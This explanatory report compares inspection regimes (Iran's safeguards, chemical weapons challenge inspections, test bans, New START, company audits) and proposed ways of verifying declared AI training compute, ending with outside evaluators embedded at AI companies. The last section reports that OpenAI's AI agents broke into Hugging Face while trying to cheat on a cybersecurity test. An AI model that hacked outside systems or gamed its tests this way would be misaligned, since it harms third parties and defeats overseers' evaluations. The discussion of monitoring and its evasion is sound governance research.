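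The four Western powers reply that Iran's obligations are not negotiable. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but say that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. They thereby address a claim that the sites are too dangerous to enter, but not the claim that a visit would help someone choose targets.

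Iran's argument is stronger for the tunnels than for the rest of its programme. Thirteen of its 22 declared facilities escaped the 2025 strikes, including three units at Bushehr. The agency had no access to the other ten in the months before its June 2026 report, although it already knew where they were and Iran had let inspectors into several the previous autumn. Visits to a small research reactor, for example, would reveal little that an attacker did not already know.

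Inspectors might partly address Iran's concern by telling the Board how much uranium they had verified without saying which tunnel it was in. But after UNSCOM, Iran has reason to doubt that the details would stay confidential, and the Western powers would have to accept less information than the Board has asked for. Refusing all access is also risky for Iran, because governments that cannot check the stock may plan for the worst.

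### Unverified uranium is not proof of diversion

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the strikes began in June 2025. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. The total contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's threshold of 25 kg for one bomb. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the effort needed to reach 90%.

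In November 2026, nearly a year and a half later, the agency still could not say where the uranium was or whether all of it still existed. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February that the agency and Western powers believed most of it was intact. Nobody had measured the uranium to confirm this. It might still be in the tunnels, or Iran might have moved it, and some might have leaked from broken containers.

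The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) contains the Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, which states that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board can report a state on that ground alone, but the agency has not found that Iran took the uranium for a weapon. Evidence of diversion would be something like an empty container with an unbroken record, or traces of the missing uranium in an undeclared plant.

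Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is some evidence that it has diverted nuclear material, but the bombing has weakened that evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer starts with a 30% estimate that Iran has diverted material, and thinks a guilty government would refuse inspectors 95% of the time. If an innocent government in peacetime would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal should raise the estimate to 80%. If an innocent government that had just been bombed would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal should raise it only to 34%. Governments that treat the refusal as proof are reasoning as if Iran had not been bombed.

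Even full access might not settle the matter. If inspectors found 90% of the uranium and Iran said the rest had escaped from containers broken in the strikes, the missing 44 kg would still contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the threshold for a bomb. Samples from the rubble might support Iran's explanation without confirming the amount. The Board would then face the same problem Blix faced in 2003, because nobody could account for the material and it might not exist.

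### Cooperation and compulsion

South Africa gave inspectors an easier job than Iraq did because it had already decided to disarm and therefore cooperated. Inviting inspectors would not have persuaded a government to disarm if it still wanted its weapons, so the three cases do not show that invited inspections work best.

Cooperation and compulsion are also hard to separate. Iraq cooperated most in 2003, when an invasion was imminent. Libya volunteered to give up its programme after watching that invasion. Iran's most productive period of openness began as a way to avoid referral to the Security Council and ended when the Board referred the case anyway. A threat may win access while a state can still avoid punishment by cooperating, but the state may withdraw that access once it is punished. Iran's conduct in 2006 and November 2025 fits this pattern, though two episodes in one country are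 weak evidence for a general rule.

Kelley warns against assuming that inspectors can repeat one country's success in another. Three cases are too few to show how often inspections succeed, especially since each became famous because the state had something to hide. They do show that force can gain access to buildings without making the findings credible to others, as in Iraq, and that bombing can end inspectors' access to buildings they were already visiting, as in Iran.

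Bushehr is the exception that has stayed open to inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors were able to return there in 2025 because Russia, which has a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran, insisted that they verify the refuelling. Iran needed Russia's help to run the plant, so it had a practical reason to let them in.

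## How do other monitoring regimes justify intrusive access?

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments a much stronger right to search than nuclear safeguards do. Any of its 193 parties can demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of a governing council votes to stop it. By July 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, no government had used this right. Inspections prompted by suspicion have also been rare or absent under test-ban treaties and the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. They are common in company auditing, where the law and the incentives are different.

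### Routine inspection of chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making more. Some chemicals used in weapons also have civilian uses, as uranium does, which complicates the checks. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with hardly any use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, including phosgene, in bulk.

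States declare the plants that handle these chemicals, and the OPCW inspects a selection of them without needing to suspect a violation. It considers risk when choosing Schedule 2 plants, and picks Schedule 3 plants at random, with weights for geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events in which the team verifies what the state has declared. By the society's count, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014.

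### How a challenge inspection would work

A government that suspects a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), and must provide the information behind its concern. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country.

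The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it. At the IAEA, by contrast, a special inspection that the state resists needs a majority of the Board in favour.

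The host may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and may propose another way to show that it complies. It may turn away the accuser's observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report. Afterwards the Council considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

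The host would get 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. Under the convention's Verification Annex, it can then negotiate over the boundary of the site and need not let inspectors inside until 108 hours after they land. In total, the host could have five days to move things.

The convention also has a milder procedure, in which a government asks the Council to obtain an explanation from another state within ten days. Governments do use this one. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request by France and other states in March 2026.

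### Why nobody has requested one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state has requested a challenge inspection, or the similar procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons, since 1997. States have held back even when they suspected violations. In the first years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

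One likely reason is that an accuser with a good case can still expect inspectors to find nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government is 90% sure a rival has a secret stockpile, but thinks inspectors arriving after five days would have only a 40% chance of finding it. The chance of a clean report is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%. After such a report, the accuser should still put the chance of a stockpile at 84%, but the rival would present the report as proof of innocence. The accuser would also have disclosed some of its intelligence, and the rival could retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser.

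At the OPCW, the accusing state must request an investigation itself. The Director-General reminded the Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat cannot initiate one (OPCW (2025)), whereas the IAEA's Secretariat can request a special inspection.

Governments have also used an easier alternative, asking the OPCW for ad hoc missions, often to places where someone had reportedly used a chemical weapon. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited inspectors to take samples. Britain was both the host and the victim, so nobody needed Russia's permission. The inspectors confirmed which substance the attackers had used, but the samples could not show where anyone had made or stored it. Britain still prefers routes of this kind. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of using riot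 control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

A challenge inspection might have made the most difference in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing three sites after a chemical attack in Douma. Russia would have struggled to find 31 votes to block it. But Syria had already admitted OPCW inspectors for years without telling them everything. In May 2026, after a change of government, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents at undeclared sites. The new authorities supported the inspectors, according to an AFP report carried by Space War, so a challenge inspection was unnecessary.

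The OPCW keeps preparing for a request anyway. In May 2025 it trained 13 inspectors with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But 51 parties had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect how quickly it responds.

### Two kinds of warrant in the United States

U.S. law comes close to codifying the difference between verification by trust and verification by investigation. Before inspecting a plant under the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials must ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative search warrant. A judge must issue it promptly on a sworn statement that, among other things, the plant has to report under the convention and the OPCW selected it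 by the proper procedure. The government does not have to allege any wrongdoing by the owner.

If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. It has to give the judge evidence that someone has broken, or is breaking, the law that implements the convention.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, explains how routine inspections of chemical plants can be consistent with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to inspect business premises without evidence of a violation if they follow reasonable standards. The OPCW chooses plants for routine inspection by neutral criteria, and owners in a heavily regulated industry know to expect visits. In effect, the neutral criteria protect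 owners from being singled out by an official. A search based on suspicion does single out an owner, so the protection has to come from requiring evidence.

The bill the department was defending would have allowed administrative warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants, but the Act Congress passed in 1998 requires a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection without consent. Because the convention requires only the information that gave rise to a concern, a request could satisfy the OPCW and still fail in an American court. The department accepted that a lack of probable cause might prevent an inspection, but argued that the United States would still be complying, since the convention lets a state take account of its constitutional obligations.

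The President may also refuse an inspection of any facility on national security grounds, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, traces these limits to conditions that Senator Jesse Helms demanded before ratification. She notes that the United States had itself promoted intrusive inspection in the 1980s, and warns that other states would follow its example and resist such inspections. The limits may also have discouraged the United States from requesting inspections of other states, since it could not easily object to a refusal while reserving the right to refuse.

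### Test bans: three inspections or seven

In early 1963, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites, which would also give them a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

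A rough calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments record 70 doubtful events in a year, six of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would have about a 24% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 48% chance. In the earlier example, a 25% chance was enough to deter a state under firm enforcement, so three inspections would almost be enough. A state that feared punishment less might not be deterred even by seven. Better instruments could help more than extra inspections. If they cut the doubtful events to 14, including the six tests, three inspections would have about an 85% chance of catching at least one.

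The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without inspectors. Underground testing continued. Chayes thinks the world might have had a complete ban if the United States had accepted fewer inspections. That is possible, but Daley notes that the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

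The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and sets no annual quota for inspections. It relies first on a worldwide network, planned to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. All signatories can receive the data, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Scientists from many countries had spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the network before governments adopted them.

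Any party could request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, using the network's data or its own lawfully gathered intelligence. At least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve the request within 96 hours. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres. The vote works the opposite way from the one on chemical weapons, because 22 abstentions would be enough to block an inspection.

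No state has yet been able to request an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). That requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Much of the treaty's sensor network already operates.

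### Counting each other's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first agreements on long-range weapons, in the 1970s, with satellites and other intelligence. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and Chayes recalls that they even opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite was due to pass overhead. Neither had a right to inspect, so they took suspicions to a joint commission. The United States complained for years about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which it said broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, after relations had improved.

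The INF Treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991 gave inspectors access, and New START, signed in 2010, kept a simpler version of their inspection system. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Twice a year the two governments exchanged detailed lists of their missiles, submarines and bombers, and they notified each other of changes in between. Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other declared sites.

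At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted the objects on its nose. The hosts could cover these objects to hide their design. Because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would pick, giving a false figure for any missile was risky.

Under a quota like this, neither side has to explain why it chose a particular base. But New START inspectors could visit only declared places. The 1991 treaty had allowed inspections of some listed "suspect sites", but the negotiators dropped those inspections from New START. A government that thought the other was hiding missiles elsewhere could use its satellites and raise the matter in a joint commission.

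Mayhew and colleagues think governments should use such commissions early and in private, because compliance disputes are much harder to resolve once they become public and political. They think the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 partly because the two sides did not make full use of their commission.

The equal quotas gave each government a reason to admit inspectors, because it wanted to send its own. They also meant the arrangement could collapse quickly. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. It suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during the confrontation over Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues reported in April that nothing had replaced it. Without a successor,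 neither country owes the other data or inspections on long-range weapons, and each has to rely largely on its own intelligence, as in the 1970s.

### The auditor as watchdog

Company auditors also check declarations made by people with a reason to mislead them. The classic statement of their duty is Lord Justice Lopes's remark in *Re Kingston Cotton Mill*, an English case of 1896, that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". The mill's manager had exaggerated its stocks of cotton and yarn for years, and the auditors had accepted his certificates. If they had added purchases to the opening stock and subtracted sales, the same calculation that nuclear inspectors use to find material unaccounted for, they would have seen that his closing figure needed explaining. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found that the auditors had not been negligent, because they had no reason to distrust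 him.

People often quote the phrase without the rest of his reasoning. Lopes also said that an auditor who finds anything suspicious should "probe it to the bottom". He therefore expected auditors to investigate, but only after something had made them suspicious.

Later scandals led the profession to expect more of auditors before that point. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported about $19 million of assets that did not exist. American auditors then had to attend stock counts and ask a company's customers to confirm what they owed. Under the current international standard on fraud, ISA 240, auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. They have to stay sceptical even if the managers have always seemed honest. They normally presume a risk that the company has falsified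 its revenue, and in every audit they test for managers overriding the controls. They must also make some of their tests unpredictable.

Auditors may still accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and they provide reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee. But a cotton mill's auditors today would probably have to count some of the cotton. Much of the investigative work that Lopes would have left to a bloodhound is now part of the routine audit, so auditors can do it without accusing anyone. The IAEA made a similar change when it began looking for undeclared activities in countries that nobody suspected.

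Some frauds are still discovered only through an outside allegation. Wirecard, a German payments company, passed its yearly audits until the *Financial Times* published documents in October 2019 suggesting that much of its business was fictitious. The company's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm to investigate, which reported in April 2020 that it could not verify a large part of the revenue. In June the regular auditor said it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

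The case fits a wider pattern found in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study of 1,921 frauds, in which tips had exposed 43% of the frauds and external audits 3%. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the study covers only detected frauds and auditors may deter others.

### When suspicion leads to access

| Regime | Owed without suspicion | Needs a reason | Who may raise a suspicion | Use of suspicion-based access |
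|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection of declared plants and stocks | Challenge inspection anywhere | Any party | None by July 2025; ad hoc missions instead |
| Comprehensive test ban | Continuous data from the sensor network | On-site inspection | Any party, but 30 of 51 council members must approve | None, because the treaty is not in force |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Data exchange; up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites | Questions in a joint commission | Either party | No right to inspect undeclared sites |
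| Company audit | Yearly access to books, staff and stock | Extra tests or a special investigation | Auditors, directors, regulators, employees and the press | Regular |

Auditors can act on suspicion more easily than treaty inspectors, partly because they can start small. An auditor who has a doubt can ask for one more invoice, and the company need not treat the request as an accusation. A challenge inspection allows no such small first step once inspectors are on their way. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol is more like the auditor's request, which may be why the IAEA uses it far more readily than special inspections.

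If a company refuses to cooperate, its auditor does not need to prove fraud. The auditor can report having too little evidence to approve the accounts, and banks and shareholders may act on that alone, as they did with Wirecard. The IAEA's Board can likewise report a state without proving diversion, but banks and shareholders do not act on its report.

The comparison has limits, because courts can compel a company to open its books, but no such authority exists over a sovereign state. Auditors are also not fully independent, since the companies they check pay them. In treaty regimes, investigators have mostly gained access when the host had its own reason to admit them. Britain wanted independent confirmation of the Salisbury attack, and Syria's new rulers had no wish to protect their predecessors' weapons. A government that wants to keep a secret has no such reason, so access depends on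 making refusal worse for it than admitting investigators.

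## How could declared AI computing be checked?

No international body inspects the training of artificial intelligence (AI), and no treaty requires a country to declare its AI computing to another. But researchers have designed ways to check such declarations, in case governments ever agree to limit the most powerful AI models or to test them before release. Most of these designs start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

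### Why count compute?

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on huge amounts of data. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips months. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board paper by independent scientists, gives several reasons for counting compute rather than data or software. A large group of chips fills a building and needs a lot of power, so it is easier to monitor than a dataset. Anyone can copy a program, but advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of them. Inspectors could examine finished models instead, but according to the paper, current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outside party.

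The amount of computing used to build a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND, that even a perfectly verified limit on computing operations would need a separate analysis to show that it addressed the risk. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers total FLOP (the number of operations) too coarse a measure for many of the rules governments might want. For example, a state could stay under a training limit and still use an approved model for a secret propaganda campaign.

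### A significant quantity of compute

Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around the 8 kg of plutonium that might make one bomb. Suppose negotiators chose 10^26 FLOP as the equivalent for AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses this figure to decide which models it covers, while the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" from a tenth of it. The time a hidden group of chips would need to reach the threshold is

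threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, 10,000 undeclared chips of that speed would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4), or 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, which is about 289 days. With 1,000 chips the run would take about 7.9 years, so inspectors might reasonably ignore a group of that size.

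Inspectors could not ignore small clusters of chips for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, 10,000 chips would need only about 96 days to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP the year before. After two such years, 1,000 chips could match that original model in about 321 days.

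*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, though the paper's range of five to 14 months corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 5.3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain over the same period appeared only at large scale, and that small models improved far more slowly. A single yearly rate may therefore not suit both large and small hidden runs, and neither study covers the methods of 2026.

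The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't change like this, because it depends on fixed physical properties. An AI inspectorate that kept its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would let more capable models through each year, and one that lowered it would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Inspectors would also need to visit more often. If they counted chips every three months, they would have several chances to interrupt a 289-day run, but perhaps only one, near the end, to interrupt a 96-day run.

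How much the drift matters depends on what governments fear. If they fear a particular capability, such as help with making a dangerous virus, it matters a great deal that the capability takes less compute to achieve over time. If they mainly fear falling behind a rival, they would compare the hidden model with the rival's latest one. The UN's scientists report that the compute behind leading models has roughly doubled every six months, so a hidden run of fixed size would fall behind in that comparison.

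### Declaring chips, buildings and training runs

A declaration system would probably begin with a chip registry. Manufacturers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report every sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips on hand, much as they do with plutonium at a plant, but chips can be counted one by one, so any difference would need an explanation. An owner could hide chips by reporting them as scrapped, so inspectors would want to see the scrapped chips. For chips sold before the registry opened, inspectors would have to reconstruct past production from factory records, as nuclear inspectors did with South Africa's uranium.

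Owners would next declare their data centres, the buildings that house the chips. Inspectors visiting a site could check a random sample of chips against the registry. If an operator had declared 100,000 chips but moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors would need to look for only about 30 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium. If 1,000 were missing, they would need to look for about 300. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and test that each one works, since an empty case can carry a genuine serial number.

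The UN's scientists describe a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Only very large runs would have to be declared, which would spare universities and small firms. The scientists think the scheme is technically feasible, but a developer could get around checks tied to location by renting chips in another country. If a developer owns its data centre, there is no rental company to confirm its declaration, so somebody else would have to verify it.

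### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They designed each layer so that it could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log their own activity | Rival states may not trust the manufacturer, and may have to replace insecure chips |
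| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked | Operators might fake the work that inspectors re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
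| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the result |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all of them less than 2% of the time. But the layers would not be completely independent. A government that gave the secret work to a few loyal engineers would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and one flaw in a widely used chip might defeat more than one of the technical checks.

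Baker and colleagues think governments could start using the staff-based layers with little preparation, although nobody knows how well these layers would work. They expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### Does the declared work add up?

The sensors would let inspectors compare the work an operator declares with the total its chips could have done. This comparison works like the plutonium balance and also becomes harder at large sites. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, and the operator declares a training run at 35% utilisation when the chips are achieving 40%. The undeclared five percentage points amount to 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.05, or 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The operator could use them to put 10^26 FLOP into a secret model in about 231 days, without moving any chips out of the building.

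To catch this, inspectors would have to know to within a few percentage points what utilisation the declared run should achieve. Baker and colleagues list estimating that utilisation, and the power use it should produce, among the unsolved problems. A power meter could reveal that supposedly idle chips were busy, but not whether they were training a secret model or answering customers' questions. Measuring network traffic would help, because chips that train one model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

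### Re-running samples of the work

Cankaya's design is meant to show what the chips were doing without revealing the operator's secrets. Devices on the cables into and out of a group of servers copy all the traffic and calculate a "hash" of each portion, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but cannot be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and a list of what each portion contains.

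Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. These computers repeat the declared calculation and compare the results. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the calculation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or a machine may be faulty, and the inspectors have grounds to investigate.

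The two sides would not need to trust each other's computers. The sealed room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the sets would have to produce the same verdict before it could leave the room, and both sides would see exactly what left. The fast chips that repeat the calculation would not be given the operator's declared answer, so a sabotaged chip could not copy it.

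Random sampling makes it practical to check an operator's records. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, which would still be just enough to deter a state that stood to lose three times as much from being caught as it could gain by cheating. Cankaya relies on the same reasoning, since a secret cheat has to escape notice every time to avoid being caught.

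False alarms could cause more trouble than missed violations. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If they screened 2 million, and one honest record in a million failed to match because of a software error or a cosmic ray, they would get two false alarms a day. A cheat could blame a violation on such a fault, but an inspectorate that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how an inquiry would distinguish faults from violations, but leaves the procedure for others to design.

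### What nobody has built

Cankaya presents the paper as a draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The design is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. It uses existing types of component, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already copy network traffic for their own monitoring. But they do not have to protect their equipment from a hostile government that owns the building it is in.

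Several parts are still missing. Cankaya wants a filter built permanently into simple circuits to stop operators from smuggling data out in the timing or formatting of ordinary traffic, but the most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed network switch. Cankaya's cost estimate also depends on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, and researchers do not yet know what that traffic consists of. Training is harder to monitor than answering customers' queries, because the cables between the chips carry far more data than those leading outside. Inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the internal cables.

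Another idea is to test whether a machine holds only what its operator declares. Inspectors would fill its memory with random data, ask for pieces of it back and time the replies, since a machine that had to fetch the data from elsewhere would answer more slowly. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that this test can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The design therefore has each side check the other's machines instead of relying on a shared one. The UN's scientists found that experts disagreed about whether checks built into hardware could work between states at all, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

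### Which IAEA methods could carry over?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. It assesses how complex each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon. The study takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

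Krawec rates a public database of open information as highly feasible. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts correct the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from model releases, patents and chip shipments without permission from any government or company. It would be incomplete because developers don't publish everything.

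Voluntary reporting gets a middling rating. States already send the IAEA some trade data that they are not required to provide, and AI companies already publish "system cards" describing each new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests that companies add summaries of the compute they used, reports of incidents and the results of safety tests. This depends on companies' goodwill, although the threat of legislation might encourage them to report.

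A compulsory hardware inventory, modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant gives the IAEA, has the lowest rating of the three. Operators would list their chips, memory and networking equipment confidentially. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it needs a central authority with the power to demand the list, and none exists. The checks described above all depend on such an inventory, so the main obstacle to counting chips is political. Re-running samples of work faces both political and engineering obstacles.

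### Evaluators who enter by consent

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They were to check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Before the month ended, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

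The evaluators do not need to suspect anything before they enter, so their work is closer to verification by trust than to an investigation. They study safety practices and do not keep accounts of compute. Even so, Baker and colleagues list voluntary company commitments as one way to run the pilot programmes that verification would need.

Anthropic went first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly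 object to a redaction.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business.

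OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce). METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train.

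Critics say the evaluators can see much less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. If employees OpenAI has not approved contact Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused it of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

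Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. The terms he quotes support this view, since Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

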